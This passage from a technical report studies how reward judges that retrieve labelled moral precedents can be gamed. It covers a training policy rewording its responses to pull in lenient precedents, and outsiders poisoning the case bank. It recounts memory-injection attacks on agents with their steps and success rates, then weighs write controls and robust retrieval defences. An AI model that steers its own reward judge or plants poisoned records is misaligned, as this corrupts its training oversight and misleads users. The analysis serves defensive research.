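| Safety check | 2 to 3 | None | 87% |

When all labels are correct, the partial rewording gains nothing, because the judge still rejects the advice. When 5% of labels are wrong, the plain wording gains almost nothing, but the partial rewording has a 13% chance of being accepted, ten times the chance for the plain wording. A paraphrase audit of a clean bank would have found no flipped verdict for the partial rewording, and a label check would have found 95% of the labels correct.

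A policy can also sample several wordings. If eight wordings each gave a vote of three to two and retrieved entirely different cases, the judge would accept at least one of them 67% of the time. In practice, their precedents would overlap and the figure would be lower. But if the judge accepts just one wording in a GRPO group of eight, that wording gets an advantage of about 2.5.

Random label errors don't cancel out during training, even if equal numbers favour acceptance and rejection. Training pushes the policy away from wordings the judge is wrongly strict about and towards wordings it is wrongly lenient about. Over many updates, more of the policy's responses can therefore resemble the cases whose errors favour it, and the error rate among the precedents retrieved for those responses can rise even though the bank hasn't changed.

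Steering also lets an outsider achieve more with a few entries, because the policy's responses may move towards a planted case during training. The outsider doesn't have to coordinate with the policy and needs only a rough idea of what it writes.

### Why the bound does not cover a judge that reads

The bound assumes that each precedent has one vote. It doesn't apply to a judge that only reads its precedents, because one persuasive entry can outweigh four others. CorruptRAG succeeded at similar rates when its one planted text appeared among 4 other texts and among 29. But the planted text was often competing with irrelevant material, since most questions in a sample of 50 had fewer than three passages in the top five that supported the correct answer. Every precedent in a case bank has a label, so a planted case might face stronger opposition there.

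However, more correct evidence did not solve the problem. On one dataset, a defence that strengthened the evidence for the correct answer cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG's text to discredit the other passages, so adding more correct passages did not refute its claim.

An altered explanation could do something similar in a case bank. If one case's stored explanation included a false claim that the community had since relaxed its standard, a judge might discount the four stricter precedents beside it. No published experiment appears to have tested this on precedents. A model can sometimes reject a false factual claim because it learned the right answer in training, but its training would not cover what a particular community decided last month.

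The judge might also ignore the planted case, or reject it because its facts don't fit the response. The bound can therefore be too high or too low for an advisory judge. A list of four strict precedents and one lenient one may be safer than the formula suggests, or much less safe, and the auditor has to run the judge to find out which.

In Case Law Grounding, the model selects precedents one at a time, so a planted case can't affect how it reads the others. The bound still applies to the votes of the selected cases if the selections are repeatable. But selection may leave only two or three votes, and a single bad entry can flip a two-to-one vote. When the model selects nothing, the nearest retrieved case alone determines the result.

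### An estimate from the policy's own samples

The 4,000 responses sampled to measure exposure can also show which stored cases could do the most damage. With a binding vote, this takes no further calls to the judge.

1. Save the list of retrieved cases for each response, including the next few below the cutoff. Add the paraphrases from the wording audit as a separate group, because the policy's wording may move in their direction.
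2. For each stored case, count how many responses retrieve it. Then count how many rejections would become acceptances if its label changed from unacceptable to acceptable. With five precedents, these are the votes of three to two in which the case is on the strict side.
3. Delete each strict case in turn and count again, with the sixth case now in the top five. To estimate the effect of an added case, put a copy of a rejected response, labelled acceptable, into a test copy of the bank.
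4. Repeat the count with several changes at once, first scattered at random and then concentrated in the cases that the responses retrieve most. The distance between the two results shows how misleading an overall error rate would be.
5. Have people read the responses whose verdicts change, and report separately those that they all consider bad.

Suppose 120 of the 4,000 responses retrieve a certain case, and 45 of those are bad responses that the judge rejects by one vote, with this case counted toward rejection. Changing the case's label would make the judge wrongly accept those 45, or 1.1% of all responses. At 256 responses per step, that is about 2.9 wrong acceptances per step, which is more than the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main mathematics runs. The comparison is rough because nobody has tested that threshold on a judge with precedents, but it is enough to make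 this case a priority for checking.

The auditor has to rerun an advisory judge after each change, which takes too much compute to do for every case in a large bank. The auditor should start with the cases that the policy retrieves most often. The auditor should also test altered explanations on these cases, because a judge that reads the explanations may change its verdict.

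## Controlling who and what can add cases to the bank

A bad case can do damage only after a person or a program adds it to the bank. Cases are added in four main ways: experts choose them, members of the public contribute and judge them, reviewers correct existing entries, and the system automatically stores newly judged responses. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) points out that Chen and Zhang treated the past decisions in Case Law Grounding as correctly labelled, which let them ignore how cases were added. Someone who runs a bank for months can't assume that every case in it is labelled correctly.

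### Four routes into the bank

The University of Washington project that Caputo describes draws on both experts and the public. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) began with 33 seed cases about legal advice, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the firm's legal strategy should cover. Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops and named the deciding facts, such as whether children play the game or whether its advertisers collect data. GPT-4 then varied these facts one at a time. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or share it with the company.

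Crowd workers see a case with five kinds of reply, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. They rate how appropriate each reply is and how likely it is to harm them or others. They can also edit the case, and the edited version goes back for rating. Feng and colleagues describe this process with examples but don't test a finished bank. The workers' labels apply to general types of reply, so a judge that scores full responses would need more annotated data.

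A policy in training has no access to the workshops, but outsiders can influence the bank. Anyone can post on the forum that supplies the seeds, and anyone who joins the crowd can edit cases and rate replies. Feng and colleagues also plan to add new user queries that have no close precedent, which would let users influence the topics the bank covers. If developers had the policy or a closely related model write the variations, the stored cases would probably resemble the policy's own responses and lie closer to them in the embedding space.

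The choice of which cases to review can bias corrections, even though a reviewer makes them. Nobody complains about an undeserved acceptance, so reviewers may look only at rejections that seem too harsh. If they do, every correction will make the bank more lenient.

If the bank stores cases automatically, the policy writes the text of each case and the judge's verdict becomes its label. When the judge wrongly accepts and rewards a response, that case becomes a precedent for similar responses later.

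| Route | What the policy can influence | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert curation | Nothing directly | The forum posts and case studies that experts draw on |
| Public contribution | Nothing, unless organisers submit its responses for rating | Case details and ratings, or a majority of the ratings with enough accounts |
| Reviewers' corrections | Which entries come up for review | Complaints, or a reviewer's account |
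| Automatic storage | The text of the case and, through the verdict, its label | The prompts, if they come from live users |

A policy with access to tools might also reach the bank directly, so its tools should have no permission to write there.

### Evidence from agent memory

The closest system researchers have attacked in this way is the memory of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. The agent stores finished tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples for new tasks. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates MINJA, an attack that can corrupt a shared memory using only ordinary queries.

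Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. He asks about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter notes, while the agent retrieves its earlier records and keeps making the substitution. The last records pair a normal question about A with reasoning about B, so the stored questions resemble those other users will ask. On average across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended reasoning, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim led the agent to repeat it.

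One of the agents shopped online and stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. This didn't stop the attack, because the attacker was the user. A case bank that stores cases automatically has a similar flaw if an accepting verdict both rewards the policy and allows its response to be stored as a precedent.

Dong and colleagues started each agent with at most four records in memory, and later tests suggest this made the attack easier. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on one pair of patients with 50 versions of the misleading note. When the memory began empty, GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong patient's data 62% of the time. With six correct records already stored, two of them about the patient under attack, the rate fell to about 6%. Retrieving more records raised the rate, but only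 to 38% when the agent retrieved ten.

Honest records protect a topic only if the agent retrieves them instead of the bad ones. Dong and colleagues found that raising the number of honest queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but the rate stayed above 80% on another and in the shopping agent. For a case bank, this suggests adding several carefully checked cases on a topic before accepting contributions about it, because a topic with no precedents is the easiest to corrupt.

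An attacker can also plant false records through a document the agent reads. In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), a coding agent opens a file of notes and runs code embedded in it. The code builds a memory of 100 ordinary records and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts. The bad records describe the shortcuts as past successes and carry the tags "validated" and "safe". Over 12 test queries, the bad records made up 23 of the 48 records retrieved, or 47.9%. Srivastava and He measured only retrieval, not how often the agent would have acted unsafely. In a case bank, a false label can make a bad precedent look trustworthy, as these tags do for the bad records.

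Checking that every record is genuine doesn't prevent manipulation either. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of manipulating how an agent forms its memory: writing false content, adding fabricated evidence, stretching a valid experience beyond its original context, choosing which records to keep, and changing the order in which the agent processes them. It counted only questions that a model answered as intended both with no memory and with a clean memory. In the multiple-choice tests, choosing which genuine records to keep led six models to the unwanted answer on 52% to 84% of those questions. The best of five defences lowered the average success rate across all five manipulations from 58.8% to 50.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it didn't reduce the effect of selection.

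These agents condensed their experiences into general policies, which probably made them more sensitive to the order of the records than a bank that stores each case separately would be. The selection result applies more directly to such a bank. A contributor who submits ten genuine, correctly labelled cases of acceptable monitoring, and none of the unacceptable ones from the same source, can make the judge more lenient without adding a false entry.

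Deleting a bad entry from memory may not be enough, because the memory system may already have carried its content into other entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one malicious text from an agent's tool results through five memory systems. It records whether the text enters memory, whether later tasks retrieve the original entry or newer ones derived from it, and whether the agent acts on it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a basic version of the text influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Among later tasks that retrieved the text, 18% to 40% retrieved some of it from entries that the system had written or changed since the attack. Optimising the text for each memory system raised this share to between 37% and 63%.

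Yang and colleagues also filled the memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. The text then influenced at most about 5% of later tasks, but it still had an effect in four of the five systems, and in one of those it influenced at least one task in 45% of runs. A well-filled bank would similarly reduce the damage from a bad entry but not eliminate it.

### When verdicts become precedents

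Automatic storage needs no attacker to go wrong, because the judge's own mistakes become precedents. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose the cases stored in one round serve as the precedents for the next. Let p_t be the share of wrong labels in round t, with "wrong" again meaning at odds with the bank's own labelling procedure. The judge mislabels a share e even when all its precedents are correct, and wrong precedents add further errors in proportion to a factor a:

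p_{t+1} = e + a·p_t

If a is less than 1, the share of wrong labels settles at p* = e/(1 − a). In two illustrative cases, e = 0.05 and the bank starts with no wrong labels. With a = 0.4, the share settles at about 8% and is almost there by the fifth round. With a = 0.9, it is about 20% after five rounds and 33% after ten, and it settles at 50%, which is no better than chance if there are two labels.

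The refund experiments give a rough estimate of *a* for an advisory judge. Changing all the labels on near-copies moved DeepSeek's approval of close calls by about 42 points, which puts *a* at about 0.4. Changing the labels on loosely related cases moved it by 9 points, which puts *a* at about 0.09. In a varied bank, *a* might therefore start low and rise as the policy's stored responses add more near-copies.

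With a binding vote, the relationship is nonlinear. Suppose a group of similar cases should all have the same label. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the errors are scattered, a majority of five precedents is wrong only 0.9% of the time, so the errors die out. If 60% are wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so the errors spread. A policy that keeps repeating one successful phrasing can create a group with mostly wrong labels, even in a bank with few errors overall.

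The model also treats e as constant, but training makes the policy write more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the true share of wrong labels could settle higher than the formula predicts. Storing only a few new cases per round slows the rise but doesn't lower the final level if those cases eventually make up most of the bank.

A permanent set of checked cases lowers the share of wrong labels among new cases. If half of the precedents for every response come from such a set, an a of 0.9 acts like 0.45, and the share settles at 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, instead of 50%. If reviewers instead caught half of all wrong labels before storage, that would halve both a and e, and the share would settle at about 4.5%. The 9% figure applies only where checked cases lie close enough to the policy's responses for the retriever to find them.

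Agents that store their own work show a similar pattern. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents a starting memory and compared four rules for adding to it. One rule added nothing, another added everything, and a third used a language model to decide what to add. The strictest checked each result against the known correct answer, as a stand-in for careful human review. The table gives each agent's success rate.

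| Rule for adding records | Medical records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Language model decides | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Compare with correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing, though only barely for network intrusion. All three agents did best when additions were strictly checked. But moral questions have no answer key to check against, and approval by a language model helped much less reliably. For a case bank, these results suggest that adding nothing automatically is better than adding everything, and they justify paying people to approve the additions that matter.

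### Write controls and their costs

Freezing the bank for the whole training run breaks the loop, because no new verdict can become a precedent during training. A freeze is easy to set up, but errors and gaps in the bank last until the run ends, and the policy can still steer which existing precedents the judge retrieves.

Between runs, the safest rule for the policy's own outputs is to keep them in a log that the retriever can't search. The bank may then cover less and less of what the policy writes. To fill the gaps, operators can use the log to find topics with too few precedents and commission new cases, with facts and verdicts from people who haven't seen the judge's decisions. This keeps the benefit of Feng and colleagues' plan to learn from new queries, but the policy doesn't supply the precedents.

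The same caution applies to rules inferred from stored cases. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's actions, and how the agent then infers the same rule again from the records of those actions. Deleting the first rule leaves those records in place. In seven of the paper's nine tests, agents that stored only raw records did better than agents that also stored inferred rules, although some of the gaps were small. If the judge had derived a summary such as "safety checks are usually acceptable" from its own verdicts, that summary could bring an error back after someone had corrected the original case.

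Someone other than the judge should approve each write to the bank. Sunil and colleagues tested a gate that admitted a record only if it had a high trust score, which depended partly on an assessment by the same model that ran the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it admitted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. A model that is misled by a text when acting as the agent may also be misled when checking it. A different model might make the same mistake, so people should make the final decision.

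Human approval limits how fast the bank can grow. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses, and sending 1% of them to five annotators each would take 3,840 judgments. Removals need the same approval as additions. Reviewers should also look at each batch as a whole, because the selection experiments show that individually genuine records can still mislead. A simple check is to count the acceptable and unacceptable cases a batch adds on each topic and ask what the contributor left out.

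Every entry should record the source of its facts, any model that rewrote them, who gave the label, and who approved it and when. If a judge supplied the label, the entry should also list the precedents that the judge saw. Without that list, nobody can trace which later cases a bad entry influenced. Srivastava and He propose that the system cryptographically sign each record it creates and ignore any record without a valid signature. They didn't test this. It would block entries that an outsider writes straight into the store, but a signature proves only where a record came from, so a system that stored its own verdicts automatically would sign the wrong ones too.

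Versioning makes the other controls usable. Each release of the bank gets a version number that also covers the embedding model and the search index, and every reward is logged with that number and the precedents used to produce it. An auditor can then compare two releases or restore an earlier one. Storage costs little, but privacy may be a problem. Old versions keep the details of real people's dilemmas after those people have asked for them to be removed. Fixing this may require deleting text from old versions, which would make some past verdicts impossible to reproduce. Provenance records can also reveal how individual annotators voted on sensitive questions, and keeping names in a separate, restricted file reduces that risk.

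### Freezing the bank or correcting it quickly

A strict freeze becomes harmful when someone finds a serious error early in a run. In the earlier example, one wrong label produced about 2.9 wrong acceptances per step. If an auditor found it at step 50 of 300 and the bank stayed frozen, the policy would receive about 725 more undeserved rewards, even if it didn't learn to write more responses of that kind. In the mathematics experiments, the first patterns took over after several hundred undeserved rewards.

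Letting reviewers edit the bank at any moment creates other problems. The reward then changes while the policy is learning from it, a hurried correction may itself be wrong, and an attacker could disguise a harmful edit as an urgent repair.

One compromise is to freeze the bank between scheduled releases. The timing formula from the mathematics experiments put the takeover of a pattern with similar exposure between about step 47 and step 166, so a release every 25 steps would usually allow at least one correction before then, if someone had noticed the error. Before each release, the operator should score the same sample of responses with the old and new versions of the bank and have people read those whose verdicts change. If correcting one label changes many verdicts on other topics, the operator should delay the release.

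Operators still need a way to stop the damage between release points. Deleting the suspect case immediately is risky because another case will take its place in the top five. Until the approvers decide, it is safer to leave any response that retrieves the case out of the training updates. In the earlier example, 120 of 4,000 responses retrieved the case, so this would remove 3% of the training data. A false alarm would waste some computing but wouldn't change the standard the judge uses to score everything else.

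On moral questions, operators also have to separate clerical errors from disagreements about the answer. If a stored label contradicts the annotators' recorded majority, operators can correct it in the next release. A complaint that the majority was wrong reopens the moral question, so it should go to a new panel and wait until the run is over. Otherwise, whoever complained most during training could rewrite the reward.

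## Choosing how precedents are retrieved and combined

Restricting who can write to the bank doesn't stop steering, because a policy can word its responses so that the retriever returns lenient but genuine cases. How much a response's wording or a bad entry can sway the judge also depends on what text the retriever searches with, whether each response gets its own precedents, which labels the retrieved set must include, and how the judge combines several cases into one verdict.

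### What the retriever searches with

Searching with only the user's prompt prevents the trained model from steering retrieval within a single exchange and adds no computation. But it makes a binding vote among the precedents useless, because every response in a group would get the same verdict. A prompt-only query therefore needs either a judge that compares the precedents with each response or a selection step like the one in Case Law Grounding.

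The precedents may also fit some responses badly. For a question about secretly reading a teenager's messages, the judge would retrieve cases of covert monitoring but perhaps none about having an honest conversation, even if the response recommends one.

Searching with a neutral summary of the facts uses the response's content but leaves out most of its wording. A separate model reads the prompt and the response and fills in a fixed form with the details that the paraphrase audit compares, such as what the user is told to do and who knows about it. The retriever searches with the completed form, and operators convert the stored cases to the same format once. Both wordings of the messages advice should produce the same entry, "parent reads teenager's private messages; teenager not told", and retrieve the cases of covert monitoring.

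The form has to separate circumstances from descriptions. A safety concern is a circumstance if the parent mentioned threats from a stranger, but only a description if the policy brought it up. The summariser should therefore take the circumstances from the user's question and only the recommended actions from the response.

A policy can still steer retrieval by leaving things out. If the response recommends regular checks without mentioning whether the teenager knows, the form will be marked "not stated", and that entry may match cases of open monitoring. Operators can search twice, once as if the teenager knew and once as if not, and give the judge both sets of cases.

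The summary requires one more model call per response. It can also leave out words that matter, so the judge should read the full response even if the retriever sees only the form. There is no direct evidence on how much a summary reduces steering, but a builder can run the paraphrase audit with and without the summariser and compare the turnover.

### One set of precedents for every response

Giving all the responses to a prompt the same precedents removes the reward for changing the set. This follows from how GRPO compares responses within a group. Let s_i be the expected reward of response i without precedents, and let b(P) be the amount that a set of precedents P adds to it. If each response retrieves its own set P_i, its distance from the group's mean reward is

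r_i − mean(r) = [s_i − mean(s)] + [b(P_i) − mean(b)].

The second bracket is the reward a response gains by steering retrieval. If all the responses share one set of precedents, b is the same for each, so that term is zero. With the invented acceptance rates used to explain the paraphrase audit, sharing either set would cut the safety-check wording's lead from 35 points to 10.

The derivation assumes that a set of precedents shifts every response's score by the same amount. The refund experiments suggest otherwise, since precedents had more effect on close calls. Sharing the set stops a policy from choosing its precedents, but a response could still gain by resembling the lenient ones. If one of them mentions a "safety check", the judge may treat a response with that phrase as a closer match.

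A bad entry in a shared set also does a different kind of damage, because a false "acceptable" label makes the judge more likely to accept both good and bad advice. If all eight responses then pass, the model learns nothing from that prompt, which wastes computing but does not reward bad advice over good. If the label changes the verdict on only a few responses, some undeserved reward remains.

There are three ways to build the shared set:

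- The retriever can search with the prompt alone, which is cheapest but may miss cases relevant to unusual answers.
- It can search separately for each response in the group and merge the results. This covers more of the answers, but eight lists of five could give the judge up to 40 cases to read for each response. The policy as a whole could also shift the merged set over time, which would matter for training algorithms that compare rewards across prompts.
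- Operators can choose a set for each training prompt in advance. With 250 prompts and eight precedents each, people would have to check 2,000 pairings, but only once. They could make sure that the messages question came with cases of covert monitoring, open monitoring and honest conversation.

Shared retrieval is untested as a defence in training. The closest evidence is Lail and Markham's experiment with a shared scored example, which measured accuracy, not steering. The training experiment proposed earlier could include a shared set of precedents as a fourth condition.

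### Equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases

A retriever can also guarantee that the judge sees precedents with both labels. *Class-RAG*, Meta's moderation system, keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate libraries and retrieves the two from each that are nearest to the new text. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then uses these four examples, with their labels and short explanations, to estimate the probability that the text is unsafe.

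Retrieval made the classifier somewhat more robust to disguised text. On texts like those in its training data, it averaged 0.938 (1 is perfect) across unaltered inputs and eight kinds of disguise, compared with 0.908 for the same model fine-tuned without retrieval. On a test set from outside the training distribution, the scores were closer, at 0.920 with retrieval and 0.915 without, and retrieval lowered the scores when the disguise merged or split words. The disguises weren't designed to change which examples the system retrieved, so these results provide little evidence about steering.

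Changing the library had a much larger effect. With its original library of 7,050 examples, the system scored 0.229 on a different dataset, I2P++. Adding 1,691 examples from held-out parts of I2P++ and a second dataset raised the score to 0.791 without any retraining. Even 212 additional examples, 3% of the original number, raised the average score across disguises from 0.235 to 0.501. Part of this gain may come from recognising a text's source instead of its harm, because all the safe texts in I2P++ are photo captions from a single collection. Either way, anyone who can add a few hundred entries to such a library can change a large share of the system's verdicts.

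Balance fixes how many labels of each kind the judge sees, but not which cases carry them. The developers tested an extreme case of this by reversing every label in the library and removing the explanations. The system still retrieved two examples marked safe and two marked unsafe, but it misjudged 99.49% of the safe texts. Its verdict changed to safe for only 12.29% of the unsafe texts, which the developers attribute to Llama 3's safety training. This asymmetry is reassuring for a reward, because wrongly accepting a text is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. But it may not extend to moral questions on which training gave the model no firm view.

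Correctly labelled cases can also mislead a balanced judge. The advice about a child's messages would always come with two acceptable and two unacceptable cases, but its wording could change which ones. Plain wording might retrieve parents who read a phone in secret, while the safety-check wording might retrieve a parent who posted a child's messages online, which makes secret checks look mild. A binding vote can't use a balanced set because it would always tie, and breaking the tie in favour of the nearest case would let wording decide the verdict again.

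A fixed quota also forces the retriever to return cases that don't fit. On I2P++, the system scored an average of 0.235 with four examples from the original library, lower than its 0.303 with no examples. In a small moral bank, it would be safer to leave a place empty when no case is close enough and tell the judge it is empty.

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe their company's hate speech classifier, which retrieves passages from a written policy instead of labelled cases. When they removed furries (fans of human-like animal characters) from the policy's list of protected groups, the system classified 99% of the test posts about furries as within policy, as intended. But the share of hateful posts about Trump voters that it recognised fell from 94% to 86%, although that group was still on the list. Replacing precedents with rules removes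 the label effect, but the verdicts still depend on the stored text, and an edit on one topic can change verdicts on another.

### Judging with one precedent at a time

An ordinary advisory judge reads all the retrieved cases together, so one persuasive case can lead it to discount the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. Free-text answers need special methods for combining words, but a majority vote is enough when the possible answers are fixed.

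A judge of moral advice could apply the method in three steps:

1. Show the judge the response with one precedent and ask for a verdict of acceptable, unacceptable or "this case doesn't apply".
2. Repeat this in a fresh conversation for every other precedent.
3. Take the majority of the verdicts, leaving out the precedents that don't apply.

The vote counts the judge's verdicts rather than the stored labels, so a case of open monitoring labelled "acceptable" can lead to a vote against secret monitoring if the judge notices the difference.

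The guarantee comes from counting votes. Suppose an attacker inserts k′ passages into a list of k and pushes out the last k′ sound ones. If the leading answer among the remaining k − k′ passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For example, if the judge's five separate verdicts are four to one for rejection, the rejection is safe against one inserted case but not against two. This matches the nearest-neighbour bound for binding votes, but it also covers a judge that reads the cases, provided the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text.

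In tests on multiple-choice questions about the news, Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages and allowed one to be malicious. They could guarantee a correct answer on 71% of questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama 2 7B, whatever the malicious passage contained. Without an attack, Llama 2 answered 78% of questions correctly with the defence and 79% with ordinary retrieval. On a short-answer version of the test, the guarantee had disappeared by the time half the passages were malicious. The defence uses ten short calls, which take less time than ten full ones, so it took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

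Isolation prevents the judge from comparing precedents. A judge that sees a covert case beside an open one can infer that secrecy made the difference, which is harder to see from either case alone. Larger groups allow more comparison but weaken the guarantee, because a bad passage then affects a larger share of the votes. In one short-answer test, groups of three recovered a seven-point loss of accuracy but weakened the guarantee. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also uses small groups, sampling several subsets of three from eight retrieved texts.

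For moral advice, each group could pair one acceptable case with one unacceptable case. A planted case would then appear in only one pair, though it could also change other pairs by pushing cases down the list. This combination of balance and isolation is untested.

The guarantee doesn't cover steering because it treats the sound cases retrieved for a response as fixed, and rewording the response replaces them with others that are just as sound.

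### Removing cases that contradict the majority

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use separate answers as a filter instead of a vote. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone, and the system drops documents that don't help.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
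4. The model reads the chosen documents together and gives the final answer.

If the second model makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest group contains every sound document and no malicious ones. This is because sound documents never contradict one another, so they form a consistent group. A group containing a malicious document can't contain any sound ones, so it must be smaller. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for when the second model makes errors. In their simulations with ten documents, a second model that missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions still kept malicious documents out almost every time until about three of the ten were malicious.

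On short-answer news questions with Mistral-7B, a malicious instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten documents cut the accuracy of ordinary retrieval from 64% to 12%. With the filter, accuracy fell only from 70% to 60%. When the attack used the top-ranked document and GPT-4o-mini answered, accuracy fell from 77% to 49% without the filter and from 76% to 70% with it. The filter increased the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for Mistral-7B. Unlike a vote among isolated verdicts, the filter lets the model compare the documents that remain.

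Preferring higher-ranked documents makes sense in web search, where years of work against spam have made a high rank hard to fake. In a judge that retrieves precedents, rank measures similarity to text the policy wrote, so this preference would favour whichever cases the policy's wording had brought to the top. In a version of the method that samples from 50 documents by rank, a malicious document reached the final selection on 61.4% of questions when ranked first, but on only 0.8% when ranked last.

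Shen and colleagues suggest other signs of reliability for other collections, such as citation counts for academic papers. A case bank could use how much annotators agreed, which the policy can't change by rewording. But this would give less weight to cases on which people reasonably disagreed.

A planted text can also avoid detection by being vague. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that made the model answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. When that text was ranked first, it reached the final selection on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read all the documents together. For moral advice, a precedent stating that secret monitoring is "acceptable in some families" might also contradict nothing. The judge could find it more persuasive because there is no single correct answer to fall back on.

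### Finding the centre of the retrieved cases

The third method looks for agreement in a model's internal representations instead of in its answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder that the attacker can't access. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each document. The change in its internal representation is a vector that should reflect what the document claims. The system removes the part of these vectors that all the documents share, which mostly reflects the topic, and limits the influence of very long vectors.

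It then calculates the geometric median of the vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values move a median much less than an average. For the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50, the average is 11.2 but the median is 2. The system scores each document by how far its direction differs from those of the median and its nearest neighbours. It then removes the outliers and passes on at most half of the documents, rounded up.

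The method provably keeps only sound documents if, within some limits on the size of the gaps, fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, the sound ones lie close together, and every poisoned one lies far from every sound one. Whether poisoned documents lie far from sound ones depends on the encoder, and Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document does.

Across three models, three datasets and three attacks, poisoning one of ten documents succeeded on 24% to 65% of questions without a defence, at most 11% with this filter, and 3% to 40% with RobustRAG. Once four or more documents were poisoned, the attack succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. When there was no attack, the filter lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the HotpotQA dataset from 76% to 61%, although Mistral-7B lost no accuracy on another dataset.

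### When sound precedents disagree

All three methods treat agreement as a sign that a source is reliable. This is reasonable for a factual question, such as which mountain is the highest, because accurate sources give the same answer. But moral precedents can disagree for good reasons, because a fact differs between the cases or because people hold different values.

Suppose the parent has found messages in which an adult stranger asks to meet the teenager. The policy recommends secretly reading the rest of the conversation and then contacting the police. The retriever returns five cases. Four involve covert monitoring without any sign of danger and are labelled unacceptable, while the fifth involves a similar threat and is labelled acceptable. The fifth case matters most because the threat is the decisive fact, and no other case shares it.

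If the judge follows each label when it sees the cases separately, a majority vote rejects the advice four to one. The contradiction filter keeps the four cases that involve no danger and deletes the fifth, so the judge never sees the relevant precedent. Geometric consensus keeps at most three of the five cases, and it also drops the fifth if the encoder places the four similar ones together. An ordinary advisory judge might have noticed the stranger and followed the fifth case.

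Filtering can also strengthen steering when the judge needs the removed precedents to see the problem. The safety-check wording retrieved three cases of open monitoring, labelled acceptable, and two of covert monitoring, labelled unacceptable. If the judge's verdict with each precedent alone follows that precedent's label, the open cases contradict the covert ones. The filter then keeps the three open cases as the largest consistent group and removes the only precedents that show why secrecy matters. If the judge notices the secrecy even when it sees an open case alone, it rejects the advice under all five precedents and the filter removes nothing.

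Sometimes annotators judge the same facts differently. Deleting the smaller side would then make a close moral question look unanimous. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent majority may not exist when several viewpoints are valid, and that their method would then favour the view of the highest-ranked documents. They suggest detecting such splits and either presenting each view or asking the user to clarify.

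A single reward can't represent two views, but the system can record the split and leave the response out of the update. Leaving it out also biases training. In the group where one response in eight passed, each rejected response had an advantage of −0.38, while a response left out would have had no penalty. The policy could therefore drift towards wordings that retrieve conflicting cases. Operators should limit the share of responses left out and check whether it grows.

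Consensus filters are better suited to factual claims in precedents. If a stored explanation contains the claim that the community relaxed its standard last month, that claim is either true or false, and other records should agree about it. A filter could check only such claims for contradictions, not the verdicts, though this is untested on precedents.

| Design | Effect on steering | Effect on bad entries | Main cost | Transfer to judging moral advice |
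|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only query | Blocks it in a single exchange | Bad entries near the prompt still appear | Precedents may not fit the response | Good, if the judge compares cases with responses |
| Neutral summary of facts | Reduces it, except through omissions | None | One more model call per response | Plausible but untested |
| Shared precedents | Removes the gain from changing the set | Cancels some of the bias within a group | The set must cover different kinds of answer | Good in theory for an advisory judge; untested in training |
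| Balanced labels | Fixes the label count but not the choice of cases | Weak against false labels | Can force in irrelevant cases | Partial; unusable for a simple majority vote |
| Isolated verdicts | None | Limits each entry to one vote | Several judge calls and no comparison between cases | Good against a few bad entries |
| Contradiction filter | Can make it worse | Strong only where sound cases agree | Can delete the decisive precedent | Poor for verdicts; plausible for factual claims |
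| Geometric consensus | Can make it worse | Strong only where sound cases cluster | Discards about half of the cases | Poor, and untested on moral cases |

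## Checking stored cases and judging whether a defence works

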